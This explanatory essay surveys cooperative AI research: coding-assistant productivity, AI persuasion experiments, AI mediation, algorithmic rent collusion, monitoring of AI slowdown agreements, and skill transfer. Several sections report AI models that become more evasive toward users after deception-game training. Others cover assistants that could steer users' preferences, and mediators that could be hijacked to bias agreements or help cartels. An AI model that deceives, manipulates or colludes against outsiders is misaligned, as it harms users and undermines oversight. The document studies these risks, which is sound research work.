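He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company placed no limits on AI use and had many new projects, so most companies would probably gain less.

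The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code. Reviewing it became harder, because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

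Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the upper figure, releases per unit of coding activity would have fallen by more than half. Each release may contain more than before, so the extra coding wasn't necessarily wasted. Still, someone who used coding activity to estimate how much AI speeds up work could greatly overstate the effect.

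Earlier experiments found effects in opposite directions. He and colleagues cite speed-ups of 21–56% on isolated tasks, but a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers. The age of the code may explain part of the difference. At the company they studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

That company sells a customer support platform, so its gains affect AI progress mainly by bringing revenue to the makers of its coding tools. The same gains at an AI company would affect AI progress more, especially since AI systems already do much of the work of AI research.

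### Whether companies would do the research anyway

Better AI partners could greatly speed up AI research, because nearly everyone at an AI company could use them. But companies have an obvious commercial reason to build them, so an outside project would probably make them available only slightly sooner.

At a company studied by He et al., monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending like this gives the makers of coding tools good reason to improve them quickly. Researchers are potential customers too, and Google DeepMind has already built its workbench for mathematicians. The Cooperative AI Foundation does not fund work that involves only one person and one AI system.

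This reasoning is less convincing for improvements that customers can't easily see. A manager can count pull requests, but it is much harder to tell whether developers trust an assistant in the right cases. Even researchers often fail to check whether human involvement helps, since few experiments test the AI alone. An academic team that found a reliable way to show people when to overrule an AI system might therefore be well ahead of the companies.

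Such a method would improve human oversight and speed up AI research wherever people spend much of their time checking AI systems' work. A funder couldn't easily get the first effect without the second. Still, the method seems a better use of outside money than another way to make assistants more productive, because it improves oversight in a way that companies might not otherwise.

### Influence over the person

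AI systems have little opportunity to collude when one person works with one assistant. The risk returns if the assistant is itself a team of agents, like DeepMind's workbench, or if it negotiates with other people's assistants. A person and an assistant can also act together against outsiders. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent an agent from helping a partner who wants to harm others.

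A more direct danger is that an assistant could steer the person it works with. In an assistance game, the robot can't gain by changing what Ann wants, because θ, which represents her preferences, is fixed in the model. Real preferences can change, and an assistant a company trains to win approval or sell products may do better by changing them. Understanding Ann is a dual-use skill that could help it do so.

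*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much more AI systems raised it than those humans did.

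| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but the system still led by 4.1 points.

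In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12 and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

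The experiments are therefore weak evidence that research on modelling people would make AI systems more persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the systems to persuade by giving information, so the experiments do not show how much a detailed model of the listener would add.

The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, a single conversation with a stranger may be a poor guide to the effect of an assistant that someone consults every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. They also warn that an AI system with the wrong goals might persuade the people who audit it.

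An assistant can also gain too much influence because people stop checking its work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person with an AI system closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. He and colleagues saw no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so some of the reduced checking may have been reasonable. But they caution that this measure misses many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain.

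## AI that helps people cooperate with each other

An assistant for one person can follow that person's wishes, but a mediator has to satisfy several people who disagree. Doing this by ordinary means can take years. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American experts, patients and advocates spent 20 years working out a new rule for allocating donated kidneys, though doctors and patient groups praised the result.

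Online platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh can consult many more people. Participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and picks out points of agreement. These platforms make little use of the reasons people give, but a language model can read those reasons and draft a text that takes them into account.

### How an AI mediator works

A well-known example is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

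Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model then drafts many statements that might express common ground. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes. The group then ranks the top drafts itself. Everyone writes a private critique of the group's favourite, the software drafts new statements in response, and the group votes again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

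The vote-counting method prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, a popular position could lose because the model had worded it in six slightly different ways. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

### What the trials found

To compare the AI system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for the AI system's statements when participants rated how much they agreed, and 1.54 times as great when they rated quality.

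The AI system's statements were also longer than the human mediators', averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so an experienced mediator might have done better than the AI system. Outside readers found the AI system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the group's opinions.

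Discussion through the Habermas Machine also brought people closer together, raising agreement by about 8 points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points and one that splits three to two scores 20. If one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups.

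Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement did not change, so seeing other people's views was not enough. But groups seemed to converge about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI system's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The AI system's practical advantage is that it drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

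The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups on five of them. For example, the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

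Nothing depended on the outcome of these discussions, so participants lost nothing by endorsing a final statement they disliked and could gain little by lying about their opinions. Negotiating a trade deal or a ceasefire is much harder, because the parties have to give up something they value and may break their word. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a Harvard University project, due to run until 2027, that will test AI support for humanitarian negotiations. Its trials with negotiators who work in the field should give a better idea of how such tools perform under pressure.

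The software also can't check facts, so it may turn ill-informed opinions into a well-written but ill-informed statement. People who exchange only written comments miss the chance to get to know each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation.

### What mediation tools add to general AI progress

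Most of this work applies existing models to a new task. Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine by fine-tuning Chinchilla, a fairly small language model that was already old when they published. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions. The improvement came from data on how British people rank political statements, which would do little to improve a model's programming or mathematics.

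One possible exception is the model that predicts each person's ranking. It is a reward model, which scores text by how much people will like it. AI companies also use reward models to train chatbots, so a better way to predict individual preferences could make chatbots more useful. This is the kind of side effect Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about. But AI companies can collect far more preference data from their own users than an academic experiment can, so they probably have little to learn from a few thousand political discussions.

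Mediation may also increase demand for computing power. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that some of these tools will be expensive to run. The computing needed for written deliberation looks manageable. In the British experiments, the average opinion was 65 words long, so a thousand opinions would total 65,000 words, about the length of a short novel. Ranking 32 drafts for each of the thousand participants would take 32,000 short predictions. A country might do this a few times a year, whereas programmers use coding agents all day.

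Better judgement is a more serious exception. Forethought would also like AI systems to settle legal disputes, but notes that current ones may lack the judgement for important cases and can't handle conflicting evidence about real-world events. Solving these problems would make AI systems better at reasoning about evidence in general. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends creating datasets and benchmarks for tasks such as negotiation, because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. But an AI company could also use a good negotiation benchmark to train a general-purpose model.

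Automated negotiation can also turn into AI–AI cooperation. If the parties bargain through their own AI agents, those agents need to plan, interpret the parties' wishes and deal with rivals. Work on those agents could speed up AI progress much more than work on a program that drafts a statement for five people to edit.

### Landlords who used the same pricing software

People can use shared software to collude as well as to deliberate. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued the company in August 2024, and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs recommended prices to competing landlords using confidential data collected from those same landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and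 expected occupancy.

Each landlord had a separate agreement with RealPage. Competition lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke because the competitors coordinate through a central firm, like spokes joined at the hub of a wheel. It makes collusion much easier to organise. A landlord who phoned ten rivals to fix rents would risk being reported by any of them, whereas using the same software as those rivals requires signing only one contract.

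The Justice Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and that they spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships. It also alleged that built-in rules overrode the programs' normal calculations and tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had approved it. There was no trial, and RealPage admitted nothing under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), so the court did not decide whether the software had raised rents.

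The litigation against the landlords continued after that. In June 2026 the judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July the federal government filed a proposed settlement with another company, Willow Bridge.

The RealPage settlement forbids the software, with narrow exceptions, from using other landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would also bar that company from agreeing with other owners to use a particular pricing product.

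These rules would ban many useful mediators. A mediator can find good agreements because it combines information that the parties would not tell each other. RealPage's software allegedly combined landlords' private information in the same way, at the expense of their tenants. A regulator therefore can't identify a harmful mediator from its design alone, and also needs to know who is using it and who is harmed by their agreements.

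RealPage is a commercial product that landlords had reason to buy whether or not any academic studied mediation, so the case is weak evidence that research on cooperation leads to collusion. But research could make similar schemes harder to detect. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or even plot coups. It also describes an AI auditor that would inspect a company's secret records, report its conclusions and then delete the records. If a cartel used a mediator that deleted records in this way, investigators would have much less evidence to find.

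### People who are not at the table

A mediator can harm outsiders even when the parties don't want to hurt anyone. Suppose Ann and Bob farm beside a river, and Carol fishes downstream. Ann and Bob ask an AI mediator to help them share the water.

| Agreement | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water the fields on alternate days | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Build a dam together | 5 | 5 | −8 | 2 |

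On their own, Ann and Bob would have thought only of alternating days. The mediator searches thousands of possibilities and finds the dam, which gives Ann and Bob 2 more each but leaves Carol with 8 less. The three of them would have been better off overall with a less capable mediator.

Ann and Bob could not fix this by compensating Carol. The dam brings them only 4 more in total than alternating days, so they would rather give up the dam than pay her 8. If Carol took part in the negotiation and could refuse, the three would settle on alternating days.

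Tessler and colleagues measured success by participants' ratings, which cannot reveal this problem. Their system treated minorities within a group well. People with the less popular view made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. But the opinions of people outside the group have no weight. Tessler and colleagues therefore say that in real use, organisers must choose participants carefully so that everyone with a stake is represented. This is feasible for a river with three users, but much harder when an agreement affects millions of tenants or people not yet born.

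### Who controls the mediator

The person who runs an AI mediator can favour one side without either side noticing. Suppose Ann will sell her boat for 60 or more and Bob will pay up to 100. If the mediator proposes 90, Ann gains 30 and Bob gains 10, and if it proposes 70, their gains are reversed. Both would accept either price because it is better than no sale, so their agreement is no evidence that the mediator was neutral.

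In group decisions, the operator can influence the result by choosing how to count votes. In the table, five people rate two statements from 0 to 10.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement A** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 33 |
| **Statement B** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Statement A wins if the rule is to pick the highest total, but Statement B wins if the rule is to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, because Eve gives it a 6. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine was tested with both rules. Both are defensible, but an operator who knew roughly what people thought could pick the rule that produced the result he wanted.

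Adding up ratings also rewards exaggeration. If Eve claims that B deserves a 10, B's total rises to 34 and B wins. The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead, so Eve can put B first but can't make her preference count for more than anyone else's. With rankings, A wins by four votes to one.

The language models inside the mediator can introduce unintended bias. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that these models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The software would then cast those people's votes for the wrong statement more often, even though they have as many votes as everyone else.

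Wording matters too, because the mediator decides which drafts people see. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning toward one side later moved to that side, and found no clear link. This is reassuring about their system, which they had built to be fair, but it doesn't show what a dishonest operator could achieve. Such an operator could use the system's predictions of what each person will endorse to find the most slanted wording the group would still accept. AI systems are already persuasive, so this could be an effective way to shift opinion.

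The danger grows if many groups rely on the same system. Anyone who hacked a widely used AI mediator could slightly bias thousands of agreements, and so could a mediator whose goals had gone wrong. Users can partly protect themselves by publishing the rule for counting votes, letting participants add their own statements to the ballot, and having each side check proposals with a different AI system.

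### Whether these tools could help slow down AI development

Forethought argues that AI companies and governments may race ahead because they can't coordinate, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. It hopes that automated negotiation could help them find an alternative. AI systems that the parties trusted not to leak their secrets could then check that everyone was keeping the agreement. If this worked, such tools might do more good than harm even if they slightly sped up AI progress.

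Even a small chance of success could be enough. In the earlier estimates, a typical neglected method brought powerful AI forward by about 0.18 days. Suppose a coordination tool had the same effect, but could also lead to an agreement that delayed powerful AI by six months (about 180 days). The tool would break even if it raised the chance of that agreement by 0.18/180, or 0.1 percentage points. A tool that brought powerful AI forward by 29 days, like the rare breakthrough in the same table, would have to raise the chance by about 16 percentage points.

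However, claims of a small probability are hard to check, and the real effect could be zero. Better bargaining helps only if all the parties prefer some agreement to racing. Suppose a company would get 3 from a joint slowdown but expects to win the race and get 5. No mediator can find terms the company will accept unless someone offers it at least 2 more, for example through a share of the profits or a government contract.

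Even when a good agreement exists, the parties may spoil it by lying to the mediator. In the boat sale, suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits that Ann and Bob report. If both are honest, the price is 80. If Ann instead claims she needs at least 90, the price becomes 95 and she gains 15. But Bob has the same incentive, and if he also lies, claiming he can pay no more than 70, the mediator finds no possible deal and they lose a sale worth 40 to them together. AI companies could likewise exaggerate how much a pause would cost them. Forethought acknowledges that lying will sometimes pay under any mediator that finds most of the good deals, but hopes that careful design can make this rare.

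The parties also have to keep the agreement, and as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone won't make them. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4. Now suppose a monitor catches a cheat with probability *d*, early enough that the other company resumes racing and both get 1. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

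on average. This is no better than the 3 from keeping the agreement if *d* is at least one third.

How often a monitor must catch cheating depends on how much a company gains by getting away with it. The monitor must catch at least a third of cheats if racing ahead in secret has a payoff of 4, and at least 78% if the payoff is 10. False alarms raise the requirement further, because they can end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

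When the parties don't trust each other, verification is the most important part, and it's also the least developed. According to Forethought, high-stakes negotiation needs more security than is possible today, and confidential monitoring may have to be very reliable to be useful. It suggests starting with easier tasks, such as financial audits and supply chain checks.

Monitoring could also help people collude. The sellers in the earlier market could keep prices high only if each noticed when the other undercut, and a confidential monitor would let them detect this. A narrower tool would be safer. For example, a monitor that only measures how much computing power a company uses to train AI models would do little to help landlords keep rents high.

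AI companies might misuse tools for reaching agreements. Forethought is more cautious about this in its later work than in its 2025 article, and warns that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. They might agree to resist regulation or divide up customers instead of agreeing to be careful. Even a sincere agreement to release models more slowly would limit competition, so competition authorities, and customers who had no part in it, might object. Involving governments could help with both problems, although governments have their own interests.

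Forethought still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, for two main reasons. Society may need better coordination to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely, and someone will probably build the tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. But if others would build them, an outside project also adds less benefit, especially with negotiation and facilitation tools, which businesses have good reason to buy.

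Forethought expects commercial incentives to be weaker for confidential monitoring, because it needs a large upfront investment and many of the benefits go to the public. A philanthropic project could therefore speed up the arrival of a working monitor by much more than that of a negotiation app. If the argument for offsetting acceleration holds for any of these tools, it is most likely to hold for narrow tools that verify agreements about AI development.

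## Whether a skill stays with the kind of cooperation it was built for

A company that trains an assistant to guess what its user wants could use the same model to negotiate with strangers. If skills transfer this easily, a project's risk depends on everywhere its results are used, and there is little point in ranking the three kinds of cooperation separately. Modelling another mind, negotiating, and keeping commitments seem especially likely to transfer.

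### Modelling another mind

Every kind of cooperation requires some ability to infer what others believe and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. An assistant needs it to help its user, a bargaining agent to judge how much the other side will concede, and a mediator to predict which draft a group will accept.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on questions about who knows or believes what in stories and conversations, to test whether the skill would generalize. Accuracy on one of the tests used in training rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on a test with unfamiliar stories, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

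The model seems to have learned patterns in the questions. Some questions nest beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol believes. After training on questions with up to three levels of nesting, the model answered 94.2% of four-level questions correctly but only 73.3% of one-level questions, which should be easier.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) also reports success on four-level questions, with no change in mathematics performance after the training. This kind of training seems to add little to general ability, at least in small models. But a skill that works only on the test it was trained for would not help anyone cooperate either.

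### Negotiating

Negotiating skills seem to transfer more widely between kinds of cooperation. Meta's Cicero (2022) negotiated with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain for support before they all move at once. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero as a combination of a dialogue model and strategic planning. Cicero doesn't fit neatly into one kind of cooperation, because it made deals with people but was their rival rather than their assistant. It is weak evidence of transfer, though, because Meta built it for a single game.

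In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft directly tested whether skills transfer between settings. They trained a separate version of a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six settings, including job interviews, scheduling meetings and haggling over classified ads, then tested every version in all six. Skills carried over between settings with a similar structure, and training on one broad negotiation over several issues helped in nearly all the settings. Training in settings with an unusual structure did not help in the others.

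This suggests that the structure of an interaction matters more than who takes part in it. Haggling over a price, for example, is much the same task whether the seller is a person or an AI agent. But Hua and colleagues compared settings rather than kinds of partner, so a method that works well against AI agents might work less well against people.

To study how theory of mind contributes to negotiation, they also taught a model to infer what the other side wanted, choose an action and predict the reply. The model did better in every negotiation setting when it learned all three steps than when it learned the actions alone. However, a model's skill at predicting the next action was related to how well it negotiated, while its skill at inferring preferences was not. A project that helps an assistant predict what its user will do next might therefore contribute more to hard bargaining than one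 that helps it understand what the user wants.

An assistant that is pleasant to work with can represent its user poorly in a negotiation. According to Hua and colleagues, leading models that bargain for someone may reveal that person's private information unprompted and give in at the first sign of resistance. They trace this to training that rewards models for being agreeable and open. After negotiation training, 78% of the small model's opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, compared with 3% before. Training a model to represent people better might make it less open as an assistant.

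### What models learn from games of deception

He, Li and colleagues trained models on games in which some players hide their roles. In one of them, Werewolves, four villagers try to identify two werewolves, who know each other and try to avoid suspicion. A model with 4 billion parameters first imitated the moves of winning players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended mainly on whether its side won. The table shows how often this model beat a much larger one.

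| Training | Three games used in training | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation and 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation and 240 rounds of reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The 54.4% probably overstates the transfer, because the researchers chose that stopping point for its good results on the new games. A second full run ended at 38.1%, no better than the untrained model, and ten runs with a lighter method averaged 45.8%. The new games also resembled the old ones, since all six involve hidden roles. In a wider test of 17 games, the trained models improved mainly at hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, at bargaining. They did not improve significantly at games defined by a table of payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

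Cooperation carried over to an unfamiliar opponent better than deception did. When the model was on the larger, honest side, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against that opponent from 40.8% to 57.2%. On the hidden side, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, although it had improved greatly against its training opponent. This is encouraging for those hoping to advance cooperation ahead of deception, but the models trained against only one opponent. The researchers suggest that more varied opponents might teach deception that works more widely.

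The games also changed how the model behaved as an assistant. In a separate test where the assistant had a reason to hide bad news from the user, the share of conversations with outright lies fell from 62% for the untrained model to 47% after imitation and 31% after the longest training. But from imitation to the longest training, the share with partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%, and truthful answers did not become significantly more common. The model changed similarly in the games, where it made fewer false statements that others could disprove and more accusations that they could not disprove.

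*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training a model on a hidden-role game made it better at both identifying other players' roles and influencing their votes. Both gains persisted when it played against models it had not trained with. A team that only wanted the model to identify roles better would apparently have made it better at influencing votes as well.

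### Keeping commitments

There seems to be no published test of whether a model that learns to keep its promises in one setting also keeps them in another. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma largely by defecting, especially once its partner had defected.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a way to train that inclination. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding, like a buyer who has received the goods and must decide whether to pay. The researchers calculated what a purely selfish agent and a moral agent would do, and used these choices to fine-tune GPT-4o. The same method can therefore be used to train agents to honour a bargain or to exploit one.

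Much of what makes a promise credible lies outside the model, in contracts, deposits and programs that the other side can inspect. These devices can be carried over from one kind of cooperation to another without retraining. A service that holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive works equally well for two people, two agents, or one of each. Commitment may therefore be the skill that transfers most easily, though experiments on training models provide little evidence about it. The same service could also hold a deposit that makes an extortionist's threat credible.

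### When agents act for different people

The kinds of cooperation also affect each other when people delegate decisions to agents that then interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation. It distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal (the person it acts for) wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work together badly even if each serves its principal faithfully. Both can come from differing preferences (alignment) or from players who can't satisfy their preferences (capability). The examples below adapt the paper's story of self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a coast road.

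| | Problem of alignment | Problem of capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the coast | A car looks for the best route but miscalculates |
| **Cooperation** | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars would gain by taking turns but can't arrange it |

In the paper's example, two cars can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a coast road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road.

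| | Bob's car takes the motorway | Bob's car takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Ann's car takes the coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they learned to take turns on the motorway, each would average 4. Ann and Bob would also gain from this if they valued the journeys exactly as their cars do.

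Now suppose the coast road makes Ann and Bob carsick, so it is worth −4 to them, but the cars' designers left this out. When both cars take the motorway, Ann and Bob still get 3 each. When the cars take turns, each passenger averages (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The cars' average has risen from 3 to 4 while the passengers' has fallen from 3 to 1, and only the cars' joint capability has changed.

The cars are fairly well aligned with their passengers. They rank the four outcomes in the same order, and their only error is underestimating how bad the coast road is. On the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, where 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones, the cars' alignment would be about 0.82.

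The paper also proves a limit on how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible outcome. If each agent makes no mistakes of its own, the limit has this form:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + *r*(1 − *C*)*G* + remainder

Here *C* is the agents' joint capability, from 0 to 1, *G* is how much they could gain by cooperating, and *r* converts their payoffs into the principals'. The remainder covers cases in which the agents give some principals more weight than others. Raising *C* to 1 removes only the middle term. This lowers the limit on the loss, but the loss itself can still grow, as it did from 0 to 2 for the carsick passengers.

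Such cases may be unusual. In simulations of random games with alignment and the other measures set at 0.9, the principals did better on average as the agents' joint capability rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. Real interactions may not resemble random games, and the model includes only the principals' outcomes, so two perfectly aligned sellers who learn to fix prices would appear as a success. The value of making agents cooperate depends on how well each agent already serves its principal, so AI–AI cooperation is hard to rank on its own.

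### One researcher's scores

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) compares research areas that roughly match the three kinds. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, scored each area on how much contributions to it would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He also scored each area's neglect by comparing technical progress with what he thought necessary, with higher scores meaning more neglect. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

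| Area | Nearest kind of cooperation | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | AI–AI cooperation | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | Human–AI teaming | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | AI-mediated cooperation | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |

Critch scored multi-agent learning low because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which could prevent destructive conflicts. But he warned that even this work could help machines collude and gradually displace people.

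He favoured human–robot interaction mainly because it makes researchers think about real people, though he noted that some of the work aims to deceive people. He rated social choice highest of the three because he expected events to move too fast for people to monitor. Society would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account, and would have to agree on what to enforce.

Several researchers disagreed in the replies. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, wrote that he would rank the areas differently, though he had not thought about it deeply. He suggested that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, firms, markets and democracies could use them to handle many of the remaining problems. Critch answered that increasing everyone's individual agency does not automatically make society safer, and might speed up a destructive outcome. Much of the difference between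 their rankings comes from this disagreement about institutions, which the scores can't resolve.

Sammy Martin pointed out that designing voting rules for learning agents belongs to both multi-agent learning and social choice, so the same project could score 2 or 7. Vanessa Kosoy added that if individual AI systems are imperfectly aligned, bad coordination between them might be better, as with the carsick passengers. Another reader, Raemon, noticed that a low score can mean either that an area does little or that it does both good and harm.

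The scores also vary as much within a kind of cooperation as between kinds. Critch gave preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, only 1/10 because companies would use it to sell products and advertisements. That is 5 points below human–robot interaction, although both concern one person and one machine. The same gap separates multi-agent learning and social choice, which belong to different kinds.

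### Other ways to divide the field

An alternative is to separate common-interest from mixed-motive settings. One project on AI–AI cooperation might train agents to schedule a meeting that everyone wants, while another trains them to haggle over a used car. The scheduler is much more like an ordinary personal assistant than like the haggler, which gains largely at the other side's expense. But a single project can involve both kinds of setting. Werewolves players share a goal with their own side and oppose the other, and models trained on such games learned both to coordinate votes and to accuse the innocent. A shared goal also doesn't rule out collusion, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

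Some projects on human–AI teaming build capabilities, and others build propensities. For example, one team might teach an assistant to predict its user's next move, while another teaches it to admit bad news. Predicting moves helped Hua and colleagues' agents bargain, but admitting bad news gives a model no new power over anyone. Even a good propensity can do harm in the wrong setting. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could also make them easier to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that a readiness to punish can support cooperation or provoke conflict, depending on the context. It also asks whether propensities survive further training. Models gave more evasive answers after game training, which suggests that some propensities do not.

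For predicting side effects, whether a computer can score a skill without people may matter more than whether a team intends to measure the skill or train it. For example, one project on AI-mediated cooperation might run a field trial with human negotiators, while another builds a simulator that scores every settlement automatically. A developer can't repeat the field trial a million times, but could train a model on the simulator. Published tests are already used for training. Sarangi and Salam trained their model on three tests of theory of mind, Hua and colleagues used settings from a benchmark, and He, Li and colleagues used a set of games that two of them had helped introduce as an evaluation that same year.

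This question is easier to answer in advance than whether a skill is a capability or a propensity, but the answer is of little use in assessing the risk of collusion. A fund worried about collusion would still have to ask whose interests conflict and who is left out.

### Whether others would develop the skills anyway

In *Cooperative AI*, an introduction for beginners, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation gives a reason to worry less about transfer. She accepts that understanding, communication and commitment are dual-use skills, but thinks people outside the field are developing them anyway. She therefore wants the field to study these skills as they emerge and aim for differential progress, rather than push all of them forward.

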